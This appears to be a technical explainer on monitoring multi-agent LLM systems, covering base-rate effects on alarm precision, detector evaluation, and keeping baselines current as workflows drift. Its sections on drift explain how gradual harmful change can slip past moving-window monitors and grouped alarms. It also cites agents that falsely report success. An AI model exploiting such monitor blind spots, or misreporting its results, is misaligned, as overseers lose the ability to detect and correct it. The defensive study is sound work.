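Overall accuracy does not show how many alarms are true. This detector classifies 99 per cent of sessions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99 per cent correctly.

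### Setting a threshold from trusted scores

A common way to control false alarms is to set the threshold at a quantile of the trusted scores, so that a chosen share of trusted sessions exceed it. Naagarajan and Streif did this for their monitor of silent failures. For their main results, they allowed it to flag 10 per cent of good runs, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms a month at the invoice company.

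As with the repeated test invoices, setting the threshold at the highest of 99 trusted scores gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The tenth-highest of 999 gives the same rate and depends less on any one odd session. Either threshold works only if new sessions resemble the trusted ones and the company didn't also train the detector on those trusted sessions. Even then, with 999 sessions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent by chance.

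Lower false-positive rates need far more data. A rate of 0.009 per cent takes at least 11,110 trusted sessions. The threshold would then be the highest score among them, so one strange invoice or unnoticed fraud would set it.

The quantile fixes the false-positive rate but can't fix precision, because the trusted scores contain no information about how many bad sessions there will be or how they will score. Precision depends on all three quantities:

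precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

If 1,000 of the company's sessions were bad instead of 10, the same threshold would still produce about 1,000 false alarms but also 900 true ones, so precision would be 48 per cent.

### Many checks on one session

A monitor rarely makes only one check. It may test message counts, delays, tokens and message order, for every agent and every message. If it makes 100 independent checks on each session, and each has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of normal sessions that fail at least one is:

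1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 per cent

Although each check looks very strict, together they would give the company about 9,500 false alarms a month. Even if the monitor still caught nine bad sessions, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be true.

Real checks overlap, since a session with extra messages usually has extra tokens too, so the total would probably be lower than 9.5 per cent. Dividing the permitted rate by the number of checks is a safe correction. To keep the total at or below 1 per cent, each of the 100 checks could flag at most 0.01 per cent of normal sessions, which can be stricter than necessary when the checks overlap.

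The company could instead combine the checks into one score per session and take the quantile of that score. Naagarajan and Streif do this, applying a single threshold to each run's total. The number of checks and the overlap between them then affect trusted and new scores in the same way, so the false-positive rate stays where the company set it.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

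The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate. Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines produce a million log records and suffer two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

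Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66 per cent of its alarms to be true. At the same false-positive rate, 58 per cent of alarms would still be true if the detector caught only 70 per cent of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, not how well it recognises attacks.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published results. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Some detectors that learned sequences of system calls, the approach Forrest and colleagues introduced, came close to the required rate. However, he warned that those results depended on one way of selecting data.

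He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. It also depends on what counts as one event, and he grouped ten log records into each. The invoice company must similarly choose whether to score messages or sessions. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent per message produces several times as many false alarms as 1 per cent per session.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked more broadly why so few of the many anomaly detectors in the research literature were in operational use on networks. Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after learning only from normal traffic.

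Anomaly detection is harder in open-ended settings such as network monitoring, where normal traffic varies so much that a new pattern is often harmless. Errors there matter more than a shop's bad book recommendation, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. An alarm shows only that something is unusual, so the analyst must still work out what it means. Researchers also lack realistic data for testing detectors.

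Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for security. They advised researchers to define a narrow task and a specific threat, and to understand why their detector works. The invoice company can follow that advice because it knows which actions could cost it money.

### Test sets and real traffic

Published tests of agent monitors contain a far higher share of bad cases than a working system is likely to. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and SentinelAgent. Bad cases made up between 16 and 86 per cent of each test set that mixed good and bad, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In MAADBench, 19.68 per cent of actions are bad, which is near the bottom of that range.

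The table applies the precision formula to three detectors: the invented one, the strongest detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* on its main dataset, and the combined detector by Solomon and colleagues. This optimistically assumes that their detection and false-positive rates would carry over to real traffic.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision, half bad | Precision, 2% bad | Precision, 0.01% bad |
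|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 99% | 65% | 0.9% |
| *Content-Aware Attack Detection* | 93% | 7% | 93% | 21% | 0.1% |
| Solomon and colleagues | 77% | 27% | 74% | 5.5% | 0.03% |

Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect on 12,536 synthetic sessions from AgentDrift, a benchmark of hijacked agents. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, and they set its threshold to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in its training data. When 2 per cent of sessions contained attacks, its precision was only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every true one.

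A detector can have a good AUROC and still have such low precision because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare bad cases are. It also averages over every threshold, including many that would flag a large share of normal traffic.

Precision also depended on the kind of normal traffic. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A company whose harmless sessions often resemble attacks should expect precision near the lower end.

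Judging each session against its task can also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The team also tested AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, another benchmark, but a precision of only 0.096 at a 2 per cent attack rate. Its standard rule flags a session if any step looks wrong, so each extra step adds a chance of a false alarm.

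Abbasi and colleagues call the true rate of attacks on agents small and unknown. They tested rates from 1 to 10 per cent, but the size of their datasets set the lower limit, so it isn't an estimate of what companies face. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a rate of 8 per cent. Even at that rate, no model caught at least three quarters of the bad cases with a precision of at least 70 per cent.

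Ordinary errors are much more common than attacks. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which groups of agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. Those were mostly hard tests, but even if only 10 per cent of the company's sessions contained an error, as routine invoices should go wrong less often, the invented detector would have a precision of 91 per cent. The base-rate argument is therefore much weaker against monitors for ordinary errors than against monitors for attacks, provided the detector can recognise those errors.

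### The study behind the 66.7 per cent figure

*Content-Aware Attack Detection* cites a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent from Del Rosario (2026), *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*. The original paper does report this rate, but it is based on only 15 benign traces, 10 of which the detector wrongly flagged. With so few traces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 88 per cent. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* also lists the detector as a set of decision trees, but it was a language model with 8 billion parameters that Del Rosario had trained further on security data.

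The model could label a trace benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious and the other 5 suspicious. Of the 15 malicious traces, it labelled 9 malicious and 6 suspicious. If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, the model flagged all 30 traces, so its alarms would not help a reviewer tell malicious traces from benign ones. If only "malicious" counts, it flagged a larger share of the benign traces than of the malicious ones.

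Its mistakes involved ordinary office and engineering work. It flagged data theft when an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. It mistook a routine disk-space check for an attempt to exhaust the system's resources.

Del Rosario blames the training data, because an estimated 90 per cent of its 80,851 examples were about attacks. The model seems to have learned that any sequence of several steps is a threat. Telling it in a new prompt that most business workflows are harmless, and giving examples, didn't change the results at all. The same model answered 74 per cent of multiple-choice security questions correctly, yet it failed to recognise normal work.

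The proposed remedy is to retrain the model on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces, with a target false-positive rate of 30 to 50 per cent. That would be an improvement, but the invoice company would still get at least 30,000 false alarms a month. Del Rosario recommends the current model only for monitoring with human review, not for blocking actions automatically. The result shows the risk of training mostly on attacks, but it has little bearing on baselines that learn from normal traffic.

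### Working with alarms that are mostly false

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the invented case, staff who read all 1,009 flagged sessions would find 9 of the 10 bad ones. If they instead read 1,009 random sessions each month, they would find about one bad session every ten months. At five minutes per session, reading the flagged ones would take 84 hours a month, or a little over nine hours for each bad session found. That would be worth the expense if a typical fraud cost £20,000.

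A company can treat the anomaly score as a ranking by deciding how many sessions its staff can read and giving them the ones with the highest scores. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor this way because its precision is low when failures are rare.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, flagging the top 10 per cent of runs caught 72 per cent of false successes, the runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. Half the flagged runs were false successes. The best LLM judge caught 13 per cent when flagging the same number of runs. These figures imply that about 7 per cent of all the runs were false successes. If only 10 sessions in 100,000 were bad, the same threshold would flag about 5,400 normal sessions and seven bad ones.

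Reviewers may also stop reading carefully. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most of them would lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. At 111 false alarms for every true one, the company would have to check that its staff still noticed problems, perhaps by adding staged frauds to the queue.

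Grouping alarms can reduce this burden, because false alarms often come from the same harmless work. In Del Rosario's test, for example, the model flagged report generation and system monitoring. If one supplier's unusual statements trigger 300 alarms a month, a reviewer can examine the cause once and deal with them together. But a fraudster could imitate that supplier's statements, and staff could miss the fraudulent session because its alarm was in a group they had already dismissed. Alarms involving payments to new accounts should therefore stay out of these groups.

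Combining evidence can raise precision much further. An alarm multiplies the odds that a session is bad by the following ratio:

detection rate ÷ false-positive rate

For the invented detector the ratio is 90, which raises the odds from about 1 in 10,000 to 90 in 10,000. Suppose a second, independent check had the same rates and the monitor raised an alarm only when a session failed both. The monitor would catch about 8 of the 10 bad sessions and flag about 10 normal ones, for a precision of 45 per cent. Adding checks made matters worse in the earlier example because failing any one of them triggered an alarm.

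The gain depends on the checks making different mistakes. An honest year-end review of supplier records has unusual message counts, timing and content, so three checks on those features could all flag it by mistake. A check on whether staff confirmed the account would add more, because it uses evidence from outside the conversation.

A monitor can also accumulate evidence over several turns, but the harm may happen while it waits. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" to address the base-rate problem, so that a system neither acts on every signal nor ignores them all. The fraudulent invoice session has only six messages, and the money is sent after the fifth, so a monitor that waits for the sixth will be too late to stop the payment.

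The most promising reply is to match the response to what is at stake. An action is worth taking when:

probability that the session is bad > cost of the action ÷ loss it would prevent

If holding a payment while somebody rings the supplier costs £10 and could prevent a £20,000 loss, it is worth doing whenever the alarm has more than a 0.05 per cent chance of being true. An alarm with 0.9 per cent precision easily meets that standard. Freezing the supplier's account could stop deliveries and cost £5,000, so that chance would have to exceed 25 per cent, and the same alarm would not justify it.

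Checking only the sessions that contain dangerous actions also raises the base rate. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 sessions include a payment to a new account, and 8 of the 10 bad sessions are among those 500. On these sessions, the invented detector would raise about 7 true alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 59 per cent. It would miss the two bad sessions elsewhere, so the company would still need some lighter review of the rest.

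### What an evaluation should report

To decide whether a detector is usable, an operator needs at least these results:

- precision at one or more stated base rates, with the detection and false-positive rates behind it
- the number of alarms per day at a stated volume of traffic
- the number of turns before detection, and whether the alarm came before the harmful action
- results on later traffic and on workflows that were absent from the training data

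*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects false citations, reports precision at a range of base rates, so readers can choose the one closest to their own. At a base rate of 2 per cent, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4 per cent, or about 24 false alarms for every true one. The tools rank in the same order by precision at every base rate, because the order depends only on each tool's ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate. A balanced test can therefore show which of two detectors is more precise without showing that either is precise enough to be useful.

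A claim of a very low false-positive rate also needs many normal sessions to support it. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* normal sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 0.009 per cent would take about 33,000 normal sessions with no false alarms. The AgentDojo data that Abbasi and colleagues used had 392 normal sessions, so even a result with no false alarms couldn't rule out a rate of about 0.8 per cent. The main dataset in *Content-Aware Attack Detection* had 605 normal sessions.

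To see the workload these percentages imply, a manager can convert them to alarms per day and compare that number with the time staff have available. The invented detector's 1,009 alarms a month are about 34 a day.

Counting turns matters because many tests score a session only after it has ended. Abbasi and colleagues do this, as does *Content-Aware Attack Detection*, and both describe their detectors as tools for auditing past sessions. Their detection rates count attacks found afterwards, so they don't show how many payments a monitor could have stopped.

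How the data is divided can change the result more than the choice of detector. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* compared two ways of dividing the same sessions into training and test data. One detector used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each call's inputs. Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random division but 0.640 when the test contained only tasks absent from training, because it had largely learned which tools went with which task. The AUROC of a detector that used the content of the calls fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

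New tools and environments can hurt detectors' performance more. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of the detectors they compared reversed when fewer than about half the tool calls in a test used tools that appeared in training. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, although one reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within AgentDojo.

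The invoice company should therefore train its detector on, say, January to April and test it on May and June, instead of mixing the months at random. It should also leave one workflow, such as refunds, out of the training data and measure how many false alarms the detector raises when refunds begin.

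## Keeping a baseline current as legitimate workflows change

A baseline that passes its tests in June can be wrong by September because companies keep changing how their agents work. The new weather tool improved the trip planner, but Solomon and colleagues' monitor then misclassified most good runs as failures.

The operator therefore has to update the baseline, but each update could also add harmful behaviour to it. A monitor retrained on a month of undetected fraud would treat that fraud as normal. It is still disputed whether any method can follow legitimate change without also accepting harmful change.

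### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is any change over time in what normal exchanges look like, legitimate or not. It takes three forms, which need different treatment.

| Kind of drift | Example at the invoice company | What the baseline needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The tax-code agent starts work on a Monday | A new baseline from that date |
| Gradual | Agents remember more about each supplier and ask fewer questions every month | Regular small updates |
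| Recurring | Long supplier statements arrive at the end of each month | A separate baseline that comes back into use each time |

Some causes of change are easy to miss. A provider can release a new model, or staff can update the documents an application searches, without any visible change to the application's own code (*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026). Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds changes in tools, user feedback and the policies on what a model refuses to do. New kinds of task also change the traffic, even if the agents stay the same.

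Agents with memory can change without anyone editing them. If the retrieval agent learns which purchase orders usually belong to a supplier and tells the orchestrator, both will behave differently next month. Richard and colleagues explain that version control can't capture this, because what an agent has retained affects its behaviour as much as its declared settings do. They found that regression testing, which checks that a new release still does what the old one did, has no method for setting a new baseline when a system has changed but its configuration hasn't.

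### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a process has changed. The chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it falls outside two limits:

control limits = mean ± k × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from a reference window, a stretch of past data that the operator believes to be normal. A common choice for k is 3.

In an invented example, the invoice company plots the average number of requests per session each day. In the reference window, these averages have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so with k set to 3 the upper limit is 4.6. The company then approves adding a check of the supplier's tax code, which raises the mean to 4.8.

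If the reference window is fixed, the limit stays at 4.6. The new mean is one standard deviation above that limit, so if daily values are normally distributed, about 84 per cent of days will raise an alarm. The company will get roughly 300 alarms a year about a step it approved, until somebody changes the baseline.

A moving window uses only the last 30 days of data, so new data gradually replace the old. The table shows roughly how the upper limit changes.

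| Day after the change | New days in the window | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.60 | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.77 | 56% |
| 3 | 2 | 4.91 | 29% |
| 4 | 3 | 5.03 | 13% |
| 6 | 5 | 5.22 | 2% |
| 16 | 15 | 5.76 | under 1% |
| 31 | 30 | 5.40 | under 1% |

Once the window holds only new data, the chart returns to its usual rate of false alarms. In this example, the alarms fade well before then because mixing old and new days increases the spread, which widens the limits. The company would get about two alarms in total, nearly all in the first week.

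The same arithmetic has two drawbacks. Halfway through the month the upper limit is 5.76, higher than it was before the change or will be afterwards, so the chart is least sensitive while the company is still getting used to the new step. The alarms would also fade just as quickly if the extra requests came from a faulty agent, and after the first week the chart would give no further reason to investigate.

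Thirty days is also a small sample. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, three-sigma limits would raise a false alarm about once in 370 days. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for the uncertainty in estimating them. With a 30-day window, the formula gives a false alarm about once in 160 days. A longer window would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to adjust when workflows change.

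### Measuring change by questioning the agents

Message counts are easy to plot, but an agent can change what it knows or believes without sending more messages. Helm and colleagues therefore measure agents by asking them questions. They build on a method from Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space. It works as follows:

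1. At each date, the monitor puts the same set of questions to every agent several times.
2. It converts each answer into an embedding and averages the embeddings for each question.
3. It calculates how far apart every pair of agents is, including the distance between an agent on one date and the same agent on another.
4. It places all of them on one low-dimensional map that preserves those distances as well as possible.

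An agent that moves a long way on the map has changed its answers. To judge whether a movement could be due to chance, Bridgeford and Helm pool the agent's answers from both dates, shuffle them between the dates and recalculate the distance. If hardly any of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the agent has probably changed.

A test of the method used 99 agents that played members of the US Congress. All the agents ran on the same small model, and each drew its answers from one member's posts on Twitter. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, each agent answered 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate), giving 25 answers to each question.

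The agents' answers about public health changed significantly more nearer to April 2021, the middle of the first two years of COVID-19 (p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker for politics (p = 0.11) and absent for sweets (p = 0.96). The method therefore seems able to detect a real change and identify its topic. However, the agents changed somewhat on every topic, and in simulations the test falsely reported a change in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, against an intended 5 per cent.

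The invoice company could copy the idea behind the questions about sweets. If the retrieval agent's answers about suppliers change but its answers to unrelated questions don't, the cause is probably in the supplier records. If all its answers change together, the company should suspect a new underlying model or a new prompt.

The method doesn't read the agents' traffic. An agent could answer every test question normally and still send harmful messages to another agent, so the map can't replace a baseline of exchanges. The method also takes a lot of computing, since collecting the answers on one topic at one date took about three hours on a high-end graphics processor. But it needs only the agents' answers, so the company could use it on an outside vendor's agent if the vendor allows the questions.

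### Fixed and moving windows with agents that learn

Bridgeford and Helm compare measurements from two dates, so any natural drift between them counts as a change. Helm and colleagues plot the same measurements on a control chart to see whether a moving window could allow for the drift.

They simulated five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Of the 50 questions, 40 had answers that never changed and ten had answers that changed from time to time, like the weather or a share price. Each agent started with a different fifth of the answers. Agents then repeatedly chose a partner, asked it five questions and could store the replies.

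Agents that kept their first answers soon scored about 20 per cent on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better. So in this simulation, the agents had to learn from one another to stay useful, and that learning changed how they answered the monitor's questions.

Helm and colleagues built the chart by reducing the map of all five agents to one number at each step. With a fixed reference window covering steps 100 to 300, the number gradually drifted below the lower limit and raised repeated false alarms. With a moving window of 200 steps, it stayed mostly within the limits.

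Helm and colleagues calculated the map from all the steps at once, so each point on the chart depended partly on data from later steps, which a company wouldn't yet have in live use. A live monitor would have to fix the map's coordinates in advance, using a reference period, and anything harmful in that period would distort later results. The chart also covers the whole system, so an alarm wouldn't show which agent had changed.

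### The tradeoff between adaptation and security

Helm and colleagues prove a general version of what happened in the invented example. Suppose the measurement shifts by a constant amount at some moment and stays there, with no change in its spread. The alarm depends only on this quantity:

(today's value − window mean) ÷ window standard deviation

Once the window contains only data from after the shift, today's value and the window mean have both moved by the same amount, so the difference between them returns to what it was before the shift. A lasting shift is therefore detectable only while the window still contains data from before it.

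A fixed baseline raises false alarms when agents learn legitimately, while a baseline that updates over time can come to accept harmful change if the change is gradual enough.

The proof covers these two kinds of chart under stated assumptions. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both adapt to legitimate change and detect every adversary.

One assumption is that normal measurements are independent and always come from the same distribution. The authors acknowledge that this doesn't hold in practice or even in their own simulation. It wouldn't hold at the invoice company either, because a month-end rush raises the count for several days in a row. Thirty such days therefore contain less information than 30 independent ones, and false alarms would tend to come in clusters. The authors say their results extend to measurements whose dependence fades over time, but with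 a more complicated proof. They also make assumptions about how strongly an agent's misbehaviour affects the chart, which they don't derive from observed agents.

The theorem also overstates the security of a fixed baseline. It counts a fixed chart as secure because harmful change would push the measurement outside the limits. But in the invented example, 84 per cent of days already raise an alarm, so a harmful change would hardly alter what staff see, and they would probably have stopped reading the alarms by then.

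Both charts compare the measurement only with its own past values, so neither includes information about whether the company approved a new step on Monday. Most practical remedies add this kind of information, and how well they work depends on whether an attacker could influence it.

### Keeping a fixed reference beside a moving one

The simplest remedy is to run a moving baseline to detect abrupt changes, alongside a fixed one to measure how far normal behaviour has moved since a person last approved what counts as normal.

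The invoice company could keep the fixed reference without raising an alarm every day. It could compare its 30-day moving average with the approved mean of 4.0 and open a single query if they differ by more than 0.15. If days are independent, 0.15 is about four standard deviations of a 30-day average. After the tax-code step begins, the gap would pass 0.15 on about the sixth day. The query would stay open until somebody explained the change and approved 4.8 as the new reference.

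The tradeoff remains, because legitimate drift will also trigger queries. But one query that needs an explanation is much easier to handle than 300 daily alarms, and a change can't become part of the approved baseline just because time has passed.

Richard and colleagues describe a stronger form of fixed reference, a frozen twin. The operator keeps an exact copy of the approved system and occasionally replays a sample of live inputs through it. If the invoice company's twin also averages 4.8 requests on this month's invoices, the invoices have changed, but if it still averages 4.0, the agents have changed. A control chart of live traffic alone can't distinguish these causes. The twin must not be able to make real payments. A company that rents its models can freeze one only if the provider keeps the old model available and unchanged.

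Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, work out a fixed baseline in detail for agents in banks. They convert the reasoning that an agent writes before each action into an embedding. The average embedding over a set of approved runs is the baseline, which they call the Golden Path. The drift score compares this average with that of the agent's latest 100 runs:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two averages

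Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The baseline for the riskiest agents needs at least 500 runs. For every agent, people must have checked at least 10 per cent of the reasoning and found it acceptable.

When an agent's score exceeds the threshold, a person receives a sample of its reasoning while the agent keeps working. The agent is taken out of service if its score exceeds one and a half times the threshold, or if nobody resolves a query in time. For the riskiest agents, the time limit is two days.

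They also show how easily a drift threshold can go wrong. One common way to set it is to split the 500 approved runs into halves and see how much the halves differ by chance. The random variation in such a comparison is proportional to:

1 ÷ (size of the first sample) + 1 ÷ (size of the second sample)

For two halves of 250 runs, this is 0.008. For the comparison the monitor will make, 500 approved runs against 100 recent ones, it is 0.012, which is 50 per cent higher. With the threshold set from the split halves, the monitor flagged about 90 per cent of normal agents in the top risk tier instead of the intended 5 per cent. Setting the threshold from random samples of 500 and 100 runs removed the problem.

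With the corrected threshold, the monitor passed all ten normal agents and flagged all seven drifting ones. The test was a simulation without a language model, using random numbers as embeddings and a large added drift. The result supports the advice about sample sizes, which rests on arithmetic, but it does not establish a detection rate for real agents. Averaging can hide a single fraudulent session, so this kind of baseline can supplement the scoring of individual sessions but not replace it.

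### Cumulative-sum tests

A control chart ignores every value inside its limits, even if 20 in a row are slightly high. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the test to networks of agents, gives the usual one-sided form:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's value − normal mean − allowance)

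The allowance is a small amount that the test subtracts from the running total each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the company's daily mean rises only from 4.0 to 4.2. Only 2.3 per cent of days will exceed the limit of 4.6, so a fixed control chart will take 44 days on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.1 grows by about 0.1 a day, so it reaches a threshold of 1.0 in about 10 days. If days are independent and normally distributed, each test raises a false alarm about rising requests no more than once every two years on average.

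CUSUM is therefore much better at finding small, lasting changes, but it doesn't distinguish legitimate ones from harmful ones. Helm and colleagues explain that if the normal mean comes from a moving window, the test comes to treat a lasting shift as normal, as the chart does, and keeps only the deviations it accumulated while the shift was entering the window. If the mean is fixed, legitimate drift accumulates and eventually raises an alarm. They suggest that running a moving chart and a CUSUM together may leave fewer ways to evade both, but they haven't tested this.

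*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* describes a method that continually adjusts the alarm threshold to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. The method's guarantee assumes that no drift has occurred. After a lasting change in behaviour, the threshold would probably adjust until the change rarely raised alarms, whatever its cause.

CUSUM has performed poorly in tests on conversations with language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on rules that the researchers developed with one model and applied unchanged to two others. The CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with the first of those two and 1 of 18 with the second. A simple threshold on a different measurement caught 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

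In the same experiments, the model's performance declines as a conversation grows longer, starting from the first turn. This is a problem for any reference window, because the monitor learns what is normal while performance is already declining. The monitor also needed 40 turns of data before it could raise an alarm, but the first planned change came at turn 34.

A threshold that works for one group may not work for another. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to monitor models that predict patients' health risks, with drift that the researchers added. In 48 runs across three simulated groups of patients, the same threshold produced 27 false alarms, all in one group, and missed eight changes, seven of them in another group. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold. The operator should choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, set the threshold on its own normal data, and set it again whenever the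 population changes. An operator with several workflows should therefore expect to need a different threshold for each.

### Baselines tied to versions

When the company changes its own agents, it knows the date and the reason, so it can record which prompts, tools, models and agents were in use in every session and compare each session only with others from the same version. A sudden change then starts a new baseline instead of corrupting the old one, which the company can reuse if it has to reverse the update. It can also label month-end traffic as a separate version, so that the long statements are compared with those from earlier month-ends.

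Narayanan and Nagaraj enforce this with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Their system stores the hash of each approved prompt. Every time one of the riskiest agents runs, the system compares the stored hash with the hash of the prompt in use. If the two differ, it suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change.

The drawback is that every new version starts with no history. A company that edits a prompt every week would never have more than a week of data in its baseline. It can keep some of its history by carrying over measurements that the edit shouldn't affect. For instance, rewording the orchestrator's instructions may change how it phrases requests but shouldn't change which agents contact the payments agent.

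Version labels also fail when a provider changes a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible case. In May 2026, researchers measured how strongly one dated version of GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced other agents' preferences. The average over eight runs was 1.18. When they repeated the experiment in June with the same procedure and named version, all eight runs gave exactly zero. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. This isn't proof, because it is a single case and a fault in the experiment could also produce identical zeros.

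*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a smaller example, in which database code passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect a change in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain one failure. The invoice company could distinguish these causes by running a few fixed test invoices many times each day and plotting the results on a control chart. The test invoices never change, so any lasting shift has to come from the agents, their models or the data they search.

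### Revalidation after a model change

A new underlying model can make a learned baseline useless overnight, because models differ so much in how they work and communicate. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require four steps when a provider releases a new version of a model that an agent uses:

1. Suspend the agent.
2. Discard its baseline and its recent data.
3. Test the new version, then build a new baseline and threshold from approved runs.
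4. Return the agent to service only if it passes.

They allow no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. Xie similarly says that statistical guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt when a monitor detects that a system has entered a new regime.

The procedure is safe, but the riskiest agents would need 500 new runs, people would have to read at least 50 of them, and the company might not be able to pay its suppliers in the meantime. If the provider gives notice and keeps the old model running, the company can do most of the work on test invoices before it switches. If the provider updates the model without notice, the company may not know that it needs to start the procedure.

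*RADE* (2026) suggests a cheaper first check. The company runs the old and new versions on the same requests and counts how often the type of outcome changes:

change rate = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

Suppose the new version handles 6 of 200 test invoices differently, for example by making a payment where the old version would have asked staff for help. The change rate is 3 per cent, and staff need to read only those six invoices closely. *RADE* treats a change as a reason to investigate, since the new version may be the correct one. It also recommends keeping two sets of tests, one that stays fixed across updates and one with fresh cases.

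The company should first run the old version twice, because some outcomes will differ between runs even without an update. If four of the 200 outcomes differ between those two runs, six differences after the update are not much evidence of a change. The measure also compares only the type of outcome, so it would miss an agent that now pays the right amount to the wrong account. *RADE* therefore advises checking correctness separately.

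The company's written rules can remain in force throughout, including the one against paying unconfirmed accounts.

### Excluding flagged sessions from retraining

Automatically excluding suspicious sessions from the data that update a baseline prevents the monitor from learning from attacks it has already caught, but it also causes two problems.

First, the baseline can't follow legitimate change properly. If the company excludes every day that raises an alarm, about 84 per cent of days after the tax-code step begins will never enter the baseline. The days that do enter will be unusually quiet, averaging about 4.5 requests instead of 4.8. The baseline will therefore rise slowly and continue to raise alarms for much longer than an ordinary moving window would.

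The second problem arises even if nothing changes, because excluding extreme values makes the remaining data look less variable. With limits at two standard deviations, about 4.6 per cent of normal values raise an alarm. If the company drops those values and recalculates, the standard deviation shrinks by 12 per cent, the limits tighten, and the share of normal values that raise an alarm rises to about 7.9 per cent. Each further round increases it again. With limits at three standard deviations, the first round shrinks the standard deviation by only about 1 per cent, so false alarms increase much more slowly.

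It is better to hold flagged sessions back until somebody reviews them, then return the harmless ones to the data. Harmful sessions that the monitor missed will still enter the baseline, though the random checks of unflagged sessions described earlier would catch some of them.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a tool that combines review with a test of each update. Nautilus Compass monitors the requests that people give to coding agents. Its baseline is a set of short written examples, or anchors, of good practice and of known mistakes, and it scores each request by its similarity to them. It updates the anchors in four steps:

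1. Users mark an alarm as true or false.
2. A false alarm reduces the weight of the anchor that caused it by 30 per cent, and a true one increases it by 10 per cent. The request itself becomes a new example of good or bad practice.
3. The tool tests the old and new anchors on the same set of requests. It accepts the new ones if AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects them if it falls by more than 0.01, and otherwise marks the result as marginal.
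4. It records each update in a log designed to reveal any later tampering.

The design's strengths are that people can read the anchors, each update must pass a fixed test, and operators can use the log to trace a bad update afterwards. But the test is very small, with only 50 good and 50 bad synthetic requests. These form 2,500 pairs, so AUROC can rise by more than 0.005 if just 13 pairs change order, which could happen when the score of a single request changes.

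Wang, who developed the tool, reports an AUROC of 0.83 on requests from real coding sessions, which a language model had labelled. Those requests came from people, so the figure doesn't show how well anchors would work on messages between agents.

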